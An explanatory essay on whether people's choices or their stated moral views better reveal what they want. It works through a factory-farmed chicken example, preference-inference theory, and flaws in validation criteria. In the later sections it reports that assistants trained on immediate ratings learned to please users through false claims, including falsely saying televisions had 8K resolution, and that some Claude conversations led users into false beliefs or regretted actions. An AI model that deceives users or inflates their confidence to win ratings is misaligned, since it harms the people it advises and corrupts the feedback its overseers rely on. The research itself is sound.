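# Testing whether behaviour or stated moral preferences better track what a person wants

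## The two signals and the volition they are meant to track

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for people needs some account of what they want. A developer can have the system infer behaviour-inferred preferences, which are the preferences that would explain a person's observed choices. The developer can also ask the person what is right or what ought to be done, and the answer is a stated moral preference. The two often disagree. Deciding which is closer to what the person wants requires a definition of "wants" and a third measure, a criterion, to compare them against.

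A shopper may say that factory farming is wrong and still buy factory-farmed meat every week. Such people are probably common. According to Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*, the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics polled 1,049 Americans and found that between 71% and 85% disapproved of standard practices such as battery cages, although nearly all US livestock lives in industrial facilities. A system would infer from the shopper's receipts alone that the shopper likes cheap meat and gives the animals little weight, but from answers to a moral survey alone that the shopper objects to the farms.

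Survey answers also depend on the question. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), 96% of US adults said that eating meat is either morally acceptable or not a moral issue. A person can consistently tell Pew that eating meat is fine and tell Faunalytics that battery cages are not. The shopper's purchases conflict with a judgement about how farms treat animals, and a survey that asked only about meat would miss that conflict.

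### Inferring preferences from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, such as a point for winning at chess, and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, estimates the reward from the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the method alongside its counterpart in economics and find that the two fields have converged on similar mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16–24%.

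The analyst begins with a record of situations and choices. For the shopper, that means what was on the shelf each week, at what price, and what went into the basket. Then the analyst assumes a model of how people choose. Nobody takes the best option every time, so the usual assumption is that people take better options more often. The most common version in AI research, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is the Boltzmann model:

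P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. The analyst then searches for the utilities that make the observed record most probable. The full method also counts later consequences, because a driver's turn now limits the turns available afterwards. Later consequences matter little for grocery choices, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that with no weight on the future the model reduces to a standard discrete-choice model from economics.

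An invented example shows why receipts may not reveal how much a shopper cares about animals. Suppose the shop always stocks two packs of chicken, one factory-farmed and one higher-welfare, and the higher-welfare pack always costs three dollars more. Over 52 weeks the shopper takes the factory-farmed pack 49 times. With β set to 1, the difference in utility between the packs is the logarithm of the ratio of choices, ln(49/3), or about 2.8. That figure only restates how often the shopper bought each pack. The receipts can't determine how much weight the shopper gives to money and how much to animals. A shopper who gives the animals no weight and loses 0.93 units of utility per extra dollar fits the record. A shopper who values the higher welfare at 3 units and loses 1.93 units per dollar also fits it. If a subsidy removed the price gap, the first shopper would pick at random, while the second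 would take the higher-welfare pack about 95% of the time.

Economists call this the identification problem. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and Rawat and Rust show that functions that fit equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. Watching the shopper while prices vary would help to separate concern about money from concern for animals. Beliefs are harder to deal with. Because choices alone do not separate what someone wants from what someone believes, analysts commonly assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs about what follows from their choices are correct. If a shopper buys eggs from caged hens in the mistaken belief that the hens live on grass, an analyst who makes this assumption will conclude that the shopper does not mind cages.

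### Asking moral questions

Researchers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views usually present them with hypothetical cases and fit a model to the answers. Kidney allocation is a frequent test case because there are more patients than organs, so someone has to decide who goes first. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) carried out the whole process, from surveying people to building a working algorithm. They asked 100 online participants to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Among the attributes that ought to count, age came up 80 times, health behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependents came next, at 18.

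The team then gave each of the top three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 participants chose who should receive a single kidney in all 28 pairs. The otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94.0% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old with the same health and drinking history in 56.1%. Freedman and colleagues used the answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient. A matching algorithm used these weights only to break ties between plans with equal numbers of transplants. They tested the algorithm in simulation as a proof of concept.

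Such questions are deliberately worded to ask what should happen. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked who *should* get the kidney, rather than whom the participant would give it to. A comparable survey for the shopper might describe pairs of farming systems that differ in price, confinement and local jobs, and ask which one the law should allow. If the shopper's answers matched their stated view, the fitted model would put a large weight on confinement.

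The statistics behind the two signals can be nearly identical. Researchers have extended the Boltzmann model to direct comparisons between options, so the same formula can turn receipts or survey answers into utilities. The signals differ in the question asked and in what depends on the answer. Both uses assume that a person's preferences are stable and fairly simple in form. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney cases and found that ten applied thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a plain weighted sum does not capture. Stability is also in doubt, since participants in a study by Boerstler and colleagues changed their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time.

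The word "revealed" causes confusion in this literature. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from choices, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses the word for weights inferred from survey answers, which it compares with participants' own account of what mattered to them. The kidney decisions in such a study are hypothetical, so the inferred weights are still stated moral preferences, only measured less directly.

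### Volition

The term "volition" here comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes what a very powerful AI should aim at. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and says his volition is for box B.

For harder cases, Yudkowsky describes volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". *Knew more* means correcting mistakes of fact, as with Fred and the boxes. The shopper may not know how the birds lived, or what the label on the pack means. *Thought faster* means reasoning better from the same facts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's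 thought. The shopper may never have worked out that they could afford the better kind of meat by eating it half as often.

The clause *were more the people we wished we were* is the most contestable, because it changes the person's motives as well as their information. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, if a shopper buys the cheap pack out of a craving they wish they didn't have, that purchase is not part of their volition. But another shopper might regard their unease about farms as squeamishness and wish to be rid of it, and that shopper's volition would be closer to the receipts than to the survey answer.

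A further clause, about having "grown up farther together", adds the effect of living and arguing with other people. The rest of the formula is mostly about combining the volitions of all humankind, which a study of one person's preferences can leave aside. For a single person, volition is then what the person would want without ignorance, error and haste. Some people may not have a clear volition. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for cases such as a person who would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. A shopper who feels guilty about having meat and deprived without it may also be in a muddle.

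The definition suggests ways to test for volition. Yudkowsky says that handing Fred box A is wrong partly because Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B, and partly because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. These reasons closely match two measures an experimenter could use, later regret and informed choice. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim in terms of the "reflective equilibria" of the human species, roughly the views people would hold once their principles and particular judgements no longer conflicted, which is close to endorsement after reflection. Organised public deliberation is a small-scale counterpart to growing up farther together.

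### Welfare, passing desire and moral rightness

Volition is one of several targets a developer might choose. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Of these, volition is closest to preferences, with the mistakes removed, so it differs from a momentary desire. In Yudkowsky's account, a whim counts for something, but it can be outweighed if the person would predictably be horrified later at having acted on it. Hunger at the meat counter is therefore only weak evidence about a person's volition.

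A person's welfare, or what is good for them, can also differ from what they want. The shopper might learn everything relevant, give up meat and enjoy dinner less from then on. Their diet would then match their volition but might lower their welfare. *Positive Alignment* (2026) sets out a programme built around human flourishing, which it distinguishes from extrapolated volition partly because flourishing need not lead to one coherent endpoint. A study that measured how happy shoppers were after changing their diet would give direct evidence about flourishing but only indirect evidence about volition.

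The distinction between volition and moral rightness matters most for comparing the two signals. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations instead of their flaws, describes coherent extrapolated volition as "volitional all the way down". If idealised people endorsed some kindly deception, a system that followed their volition would deceive. Yudkowsky includes people's moral beliefs in the extrapolation as part of what moves them, but gives those beliefs no separate authority over the result. The correct answer to a moral survey question may therefore differ from the person's volition. The shopper could sincerely and correctly judge that factory farming is wrong, yet still want the cheap chicken after full information and long thought. Proving that factory farming is wrong would not show that the survey had tracked what the shopper wants.

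### Reasons to suspect each signal

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as noise that should average out over a long enough record, but the effects of habit do not. If the shopper chose a brand years ago and has reached for it ever since, 49 purchases may contain little more information than one. Temptation and ignorance of how the farm operates also push the choice in the same direction each week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people depart from the best choice systematically, through framing effects, loss aversion and reliance on rules of thumb. An analyst could try to model those errors, but a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which they cite, implies that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to rule out even the possibility that people act against their own preferences.

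Purchases may also measure something other than what the developer wants to know. *The Supply Chain's Role in Improving Animal Welfare* describes animal welfare as a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it once anyone has secured it. One shopper's purchase changes almost nothing on the farms, so a person can reasonably decline to pay extra alone and still want a law that makes everybody pay. Their receipts will show that they didn't pay extra, but not that they want the law.

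That paper gives equal reason to doubt stated preferences. It says citizens' votes for better welfare may be "cheap talk", meaning answers that commit them to nothing, unless they are willing to support suppliers who meet higher standards. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) adds that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. *Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices* reports that 30% of UK consumers said they were very concerned about environmental issues, but only 5% carried this into ethical food choices. These figures cannot show whether the statements or the choices better reflect what people want. The gap would look the same whether the 30% overstated their concern or habit and price kept most of them from acting on a real one.

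Answers about animal farming also depend a good deal on the question. When Sentience Institute surveyed 1,094 US adults in October 2017, close to half favoured banning factory farms, while nearly all respondents also said that whether to eat meat is up to the individual. For Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, researchers instead described a proposal to make slaughterhouses illegal and gave a short argument on each side. According to Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming*, support in the first survey, of 700 people, was 20%, but only about 8% among those who also had to explain their reasoning. In a second survey, of 2,698 people, everyone had to explain their reasoning and nearly 16% supported the ban, which weakens the evidence that much of the support was thin and gave way when people were asked for a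 reason.

### Four candidate criteria

Because there are grounds for doubting both signals, the result of comparing them depends on the criterion used to judge them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, made such a comparison for choices between lotteries, which had no moral content. Their 267 participants chose from 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. An agent given a participant's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent given the written instructions predicted 71%. Using the participant's own later choices as the criterion is reasonable for small gambles with the odds on display. For the shopper, the equivalent would be next month's receipts, and any habit or ignorance that shaped the old receipts would shape those too.

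Researchers who want a better measure have four main candidates. The first is later regret, meaning whether the person comes to wish they had chosen differently. The second is endorsement after reflection, which treats the preference a person stands by after thinking the conflict over as the correct one. The third is opinion change in deliberative polls, where a sample of the public reads balanced briefings and discusses an issue before answering again. These changes indicate how views shift when people learn and argue together. The fourth is choice under informed conditions, meaning what people choose once they have the relevant facts and a fair chance to use them. This comes closest to what economists call normative preferences.

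## When a validation criterion is circular

Collecting more receipts can confirm how a shopper behaves without confirming an estimate of what the shopper wants, because habit and ignorance carry over from one year's purchases to the next.

### Why behaviour cannot validate itself

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each possible action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Together, p and R produce a policy, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. An observer must infer R from this policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy and the environment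 perfectly, so watching the person further would reveal nothing new.

Every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from it. Suppose a shopper always buys the factory-farmed pack. The shopper could be rational and want cheap chicken, or be anti-rational, want to avoid factory farming, and reliably pick whatever they want least. They could also have no wants about chicken at all and take the same pack every week out of habit. These three descriptions give identical predictions for every future purchase, so testing them on new purchases cannot separate them. Varying the prices doesn't separate them either, although it does help to separate concern about money from concern for animals.

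The Boltzmann model contains the same ambiguity, because only the product of β and utility affects the predicted choices. A utility difference of 2.8 in favour of the factory-farmed pack with β = 1 predicts 49 factory-farmed purchases out of 52, and so does a difference of 2.8 in favour of the *higher-welfare* pack with β = −1. Analysts set β above zero because they assume that people tend to choose what they want, but they cannot test that assumption with receipts.

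When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose we have the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the shopper's behaviour. A few extra lines can run that program, obtain the behaviour, and attach it to a planner that ignores goals, so the indifferent description is never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the rational and anti-rational descriptions of the shopper are about equally simple.

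Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description most people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones, because it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal and easier to dispute, because a complicated description can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If people act on wants combined with particular faults, the reasonable description might be the simplest. But the sign reversal works on reasonable descriptions too, so an analyst still could not use simplicity to tell the shopper's wants from their opposites.

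People rule out the anti-rational shopper because they already assume that others mostly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one about a person's goals or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Ruling out absurd cases doesn't settle ordinary disputes. One analyst may see a shopper who wants cheap chicken, and another may see a shopper who wants the higher-welfare pack but gives in to the price every week.

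Opposite goals can explain the same act even when the person acts rationally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice matches Bob's bet with a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has them.

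*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) derives a bound on how reliably a procedure can choose the action a person prefers from records alone. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person, but the person prefers a different action in each. Such a procedure must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time. More records of the same kind do not improve this bound, but reliable declarations of preference, interventions, or justified limits on which worlds are possible can.

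Some researchers avoid the problem by starting with cases where they already know the goal. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer the goal directly from behaviour, even behaviour that serves the goal badly. The method performs well on simulated robot tasks, where the experimenters set the goals. Rawat and Rust note a similar case in sport, where an analyst can assume that a server wants to win and then estimate what the server believes. But nobody knows the shopper's goal in advance, and a criterion for volition is supposed to identify it.

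Asking the shopper also requires an assumption. Answering a survey is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it. A sincere objector would say "Factory farming is wrong", but so would someone who was being polite. A researcher who trusts the answer assumes that people know their own views and report them honestly. That may be a good assumption, but the answer itself is not evidence for it.

### Four faults in a criterion

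Every criterion therefore depends on some normative assumption, and a researcher can defend one openly. The comparison can still go wrong in four ways.

**Definitional circularity** occurs when the criterion is part of the definition of "volition". Yudkowsky defines volition partly as what a person would want if they knew more. Suppose a researcher explains to shoppers how each farm operates, records which pack they then take, and concludes that informed choice agrees with volition. The definition guaranteed that agreement, so it is not an empirical finding.

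A circular criterion may still be usable as a specification. For example, a researcher can specify volition as what shoppers choose after a certain kind of briefing, then measure whether receipts or survey answers better predict those choices. The study is informative because the result could go either way, but it can't show that the researcher has defined volition correctly. It can show only that one signal tracks volition better if volition means this, so a critic who defines volition differently has no reason to accept that the signal tracks it better. The researcher must also show that the briefing met the specification, since a shopper who sat through it without understanding it has not made an informed choice.

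**Same-source circularity** arises when the criterion is another measure of one of the signals being compared. For example, next month's receipts are another measure of behaviour, and a reworded moral survey is another measure of stated preferences. The signal that shares its source with the criterion has a large advantage from the start.

**Shared error** arises when one bias affects both the criterion and one of the signals. A shopper who wants to impress an interviewer may exaggerate both their concern for animals and their regret about buying the cheap pack. The two answers are about different things, but they agree partly because the shopper had the same motive for both.

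Nutrition researchers have run into this problem with food records. *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies* reports that food diaries, recalls and questionnaires agree well with one another, but biological markers show that people misreport what they eat. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* compared a questionnaire with repeated 24-hour recalls and warned that correlated errors could make the questionnaire look more valid than it was. The study therefore also measured blood levels of nutrients such as folate, because errors in a blood test are unlikely to depend on how a woman describes her meals. It's much harder to find a similarly independent measure of what a person wants.

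**Induced change** arises when a test creates the preference it records. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from the resulting sales that they really like the product. They also cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, then argued for one of the answers, after which some participants changed their minds.

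Induced change is hard to recognise because a change of mind that comes from learning something is compatible with a person's volition. A shopper who gives up cheap chicken after an hour with an animal campaigner may have discovered what they wanted all along, or the campaigner may have talked them into it. If an hour with a poultry producer would have moved the same shopper just as far the other way, it is more likely that the campaigner talked them into it.

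### How shared error can reverse a result

A small model shows how much damage shared error can do. Let V be a person's volition on some question, measured as a number that varies between people with variance 1. Behaviour (B), statement (S) and criterion (C) each equal V plus an error:

B = V + e_B,  S = V + e_S,  C = V + e_C

Suppose the errors have variances of 1 for behaviour, 2 for the statement and 1 for the criterion, and none of them depends on V. Behaviour is then the better signal, because its correlation with volition is 1/√2 (0.71), compared with 1/√3 (0.58) for the statement.

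A researcher cannot observe V and has to use the criterion instead. The correlation between the statement and the criterion is

Corr(S, C) = (1 + Cov(e_S, e_C)) / √(3 × 2)

where 3 and 2 are the total variances of the statement and the criterion. The formula for behaviour is the same except that the total variances are 2 and 2. If all the errors are independent, the covariance is zero, and the criterion correlates 0.50 with behaviour and 0.41 with the statement. Both figures are too low, but they rank the signals correctly. Now suppose that the errors of the statement and the criterion have a covariance of 0.6, perhaps because the wish to look good affects both.

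| Signal | True correlation with volition | Correlation with criterion, independent errors | Correlation with criterion, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Statement | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The statement now appears more accurate than behaviour, although neither signal's accuracy has changed. A much smaller covariance would still spoil the comparison, since the two signals tie at about 0.22, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16 between the two errors. Recruiting more participants would only make the misleading figure of 0.65 more precise. Estimating accuracy from three imperfect measures can also fail. If the analyst wrongly assumes independent errors, the same data give estimates of 0.73 for the statement and 0.56 for behaviour.

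Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they judge a new test against an imperfect one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that errors in the reference usually make a new test look worse than it is if they are independent of the new test's errors, but can make it look better if the two are strongly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of true cases and the reference test detects half. If the tests miss patients independently, the comparison correctly gives the new test a detection rate of 80%. If their errors among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, it wrongly gives 96%.

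Errors shared with the criterion distort a comparison most when they favour one signal. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of two tests judged against an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in accuracy were badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The model of volition is similar. If behaviour's error also had a covariance of 0.6 with the criterion's, behaviour would correlate 0.80 with the criterion, still above the statement's 0.65. A researcher who cannot remove a bias should at least check whether it affects both signals.

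An extreme case of circularity is a criterion that comes from the same source as the measure being tested. Suppose the criterion is another year of receipts and the shopper's error is a fixed habit, identical in both years. Behaviour then correlates perfectly with the criterion but still correlates at 0.71 with volition.

### Choices judged by choices, values judged by values

Two studies from 2026 compared stated and revealed preferences and favoured opposite sides. In each, the criterion closely resembled the signal that did better.

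Ellis and Huang recruited US adults online and used participants' later choices between lotteries as the criterion, which they call the "ground truth". The AI agent that saw a participant's earlier choices narrowly beat the one that followed written instructions, by 74% to 71%. Participants had good reason to take both the choosing and the writing seriously, because their bonus depended on a lottery picked either by them or by one of the agents. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that the later choices would be the criterion, so that nobody would choose simply to match their own instructions.

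An agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65% of the new choices. An agent shown just two suitable earlier choices did as well as one given the participant's written instructions. Much of the gap between learning from choices and learning from instructions came from people's difficulty in describing how they choose. When the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the instructions from a participant's earlier choices, an agent that followed them predicted 73%. Among participants for whom one agent did better, 56% delegated to that agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

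These results are good evidence about how to tell an agent what a person will choose. They are weaker evidence about volition, because they test predictions from a person's choices against more of that person's choices. The participants who violated expected utility theory show why this matters. Some people, for example, reverse their preference between two gambles when the experimenter reduces the chances of winning in both by the same factor. Participants who showed no such violations were about equally predictable from their choices and from their instructions. Each additional type of violation lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of predictions from choices by only 2.6.

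The choice-based agent may be getting credit for repeating such reversals, which it deserves only if they are real preferences rather than mistakes. The match rate would be the same either way, and people disagree about which they are. In Slovic and Tversky's experiment, participants gave different answers about what was rational in a puzzle of this kind. Ellis and Huang themselves note that a person's true preferences may be unclear where the two signals diverge, for example because of a bias towards immediate rewards or a wish to give socially acceptable answers.

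In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 US social media users aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Then they divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions showed no such preference. Kim and colleagues kept only people who had reacted to low-quality news and then given such content at most one coin, so the sample cannot show how common the gap is.

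Within about a week of the survey, each participant designed a feed for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They named the values that should guide the feed, then ranked posts from a set of 15. Kim and colleagues used these feeds to check whether the coins had measured what the researchers intended. They converted each participant's coins into a ranking and found that it was closer to the feed the participant had designed than to a feed ordered by the posts' original popularity on Facebook. They also asked 14 participants how they had divided the coins, and the participants said they had followed their values rather than their immediate reactions.

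This shows that participants applied similar values in two tasks and that people can turn broad values into a ranking. Most participants preferred the result to the popularity-based feed, although four of the 20 participants designed feeds much like it. But both tasks asked what a good feed should contain, so the check has the same-source fault in the opposite direction. A wish to appear responsible could also have influenced both. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce that pressure, but this meant participants were deciding what somebody else should see. The popularity-based feed was also an odd stand-in for behaviour, because it reflected other Facebook users' reactions, not the participants' own.

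Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "'true' preferences may be impossible to ascertain", but argue that stated preferences are a closer proxy than behaviour because participants had time to reflect. That is a reasonable normative assumption, but their data do not test it. If they had used a second minute of scrolling as the criterion, participants' earlier reactions would probably have predicted it better than the coins did. If Ellis and Huang had asked participants to describe their approach to gambling a second time, the written instructions would probably have done better. Neither change would have brought the studies closer to measuring volition.

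### Judging a report by its intended use

A third study from 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looks at what each kind of report is good for. It analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. The participants then held a median of six conversations each. They rated several AI models' answers to the opening question of each conversation, 29,347 answers in all.

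Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a measure of safety. On this measure, people who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward it more (the average coefficient linking priorities to ratings was 0.00). They then used other participants' impressions of each model. This time, people who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it (average coefficient 0.85). Some of the apparent gap between what people say and what they do may therefore come from poor measures of the qualities they name. For example, a shopper who cares about "animal welfare" may look inconsistent if the analyst counts only purchases with a particular label.

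People also rewarded things the survey had never mentioned, such as length. Ratings rose by about 5.6 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of length. Participants' rankings of the seven qualities revealed little about how much they favoured longer answers. Their specific complaints revealed more, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Even so, personal information of any kind barely improved predictions of which answers a person would prefer. The largest gain was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general prefer.

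Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a preference report against its intended use, whether that is explaining how people perceive an answer, estimating how much weight they give to a feature such as length, or predicting their next choice. By that standard, the lottery experiment would be a fair test of an agent that must predict a person's next gamble, and next month's receipts would be a fair test of an app that fills a shopper's usual basket.

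The advice is less helpful when the intended use is to act on someone's volition. A developer can learn from ratings that people reward long answers, but not whether they would still want to reward length if they noticed themselves doing it. To evaluate a report for that purpose, a researcher needs evidence of how the person judges their own choices, or of what they would choose in better conditions.

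## Later regret as the test

Shoppers who regret a purchase have judged it themselves, so researchers don't have to decide what was good for them. For example, a shopper may get home, read the label on the cheap pack and wish they had bought the other one.

Regret can mean several things. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses the word for wishing, all things considered, that one had not done something. People can see something bad in a choice without regretting it in this sense. A shopper can be sorry about the hens and still, on balance, prefer to have saved the three dollars. Only regret in Harman's sense is a plausible measure of what a person wants.

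### The case for regret

Regret is useful as a test mainly because it comes later, when people usually know more than they did when they chose and are no longer hungry, hurried or standing in front of the shelf. Their judgement is therefore less affected by the ignorance and haste that volition is supposed to exclude. Because the judgement is also their own, the researcher needs no theory of what a good life or a good diet looks like.

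People already rely on this test when they plan. In one of Harman's examples, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and she reasons that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow. She thinks this is good reasoning because she will be glad that the evening went better, which is also the reason to work. Later gladness is usually a sign that the choice was right, though it doesn't make the choice right.

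Later regret can count against either behaviour or stated moral preferences. A shopper who passes over the higher-welfare pack may come to wish they had paid for it, while one who buys it may wish they had kept the money. Regret therefore doesn't obviously favour either signal, whereas another year of receipts would tend to favour behaviour and another moral survey would tend to favour stated preferences.

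### Feedback before and after the outcome

The clearest experimental support comes from research on training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers and the developer trains the system to earn higher ratings. The ratings usually come straight after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the judgement behind such a rating foresight, because the person has to predict how things will turn out. They compare it with hindsight, which is a judgement made after the person has seen an outcome. In simplified form, the two values are:

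Foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from b

Hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from w

U(s) is how well things go for the person if the world is in state s. The distribution b is what the person believes about the world after talking to the AI, and w is a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the AI tells them. An AI can raise the foresight value by shifting b to make the person too optimistic.

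Suppose a television with the right screen is worth 1 to a buyer and one with the wrong screen is worth −1. After a glowing description, the buyer is 90% sure the screen is right, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the true chance is 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A chatbot that learns from foresight is rewarded for making the buyer even more confident, whereas learning from hindsight rewards it only if the buyer ends up with a better television.

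Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on either immediate or hindsight feedback. An AI model played the shopper and rated the assistants, and in the hindsight version it saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving its rating. In simulations with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the shopper's actual results got worse. One assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when none did. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the televisions met the requirement.

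The team then recruited 200 people online to use the finished assistants. Each participant saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution". They asked the assistant about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

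| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed the requirement. For a product that met it, true utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the participant paid.

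The two groups were about equally satisfied when they made their decisions, although one group's assistant gave much worse advice. In that group, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. A researcher who looked only at the first rating would have missed the problem, which showed up in both the second rating and the returns.

The experiment could show this so clearly because Liang and colleagues had assigned the requirements, so they knew before anyone went shopping which purchases would be mistakes. Participants were told to want 8K resolution, and returning a television without it followed almost automatically. The result shows that regret can reveal a factual mistake once somebody points it out, but not that regret reveals what people want. Nobody assigns a real shopper's requirements about hens, so nobody can look them up to check whether the regret matches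 them.

### People who never find out

Outside an experiment, there may be nobody to reveal the mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. They had an AI model rate each conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

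To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average, so, as in the shopping experiment, people liked the advice at the time.

The share of thumbs up was below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had taken an action, or adopted a value judgement, that was not truly theirs. In about 50 cases from the main sample, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once. One complaint was "It wasn't me." The lower approval is weaker evidence for regret as a criterion than it seems, because part of the drop results from how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. The signs they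 used often included expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up.

Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, giving more thumbs up than average even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. A cluster of about 50 such cases included people who had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories, some of whom had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Most still believed the theories and expressed no regret.

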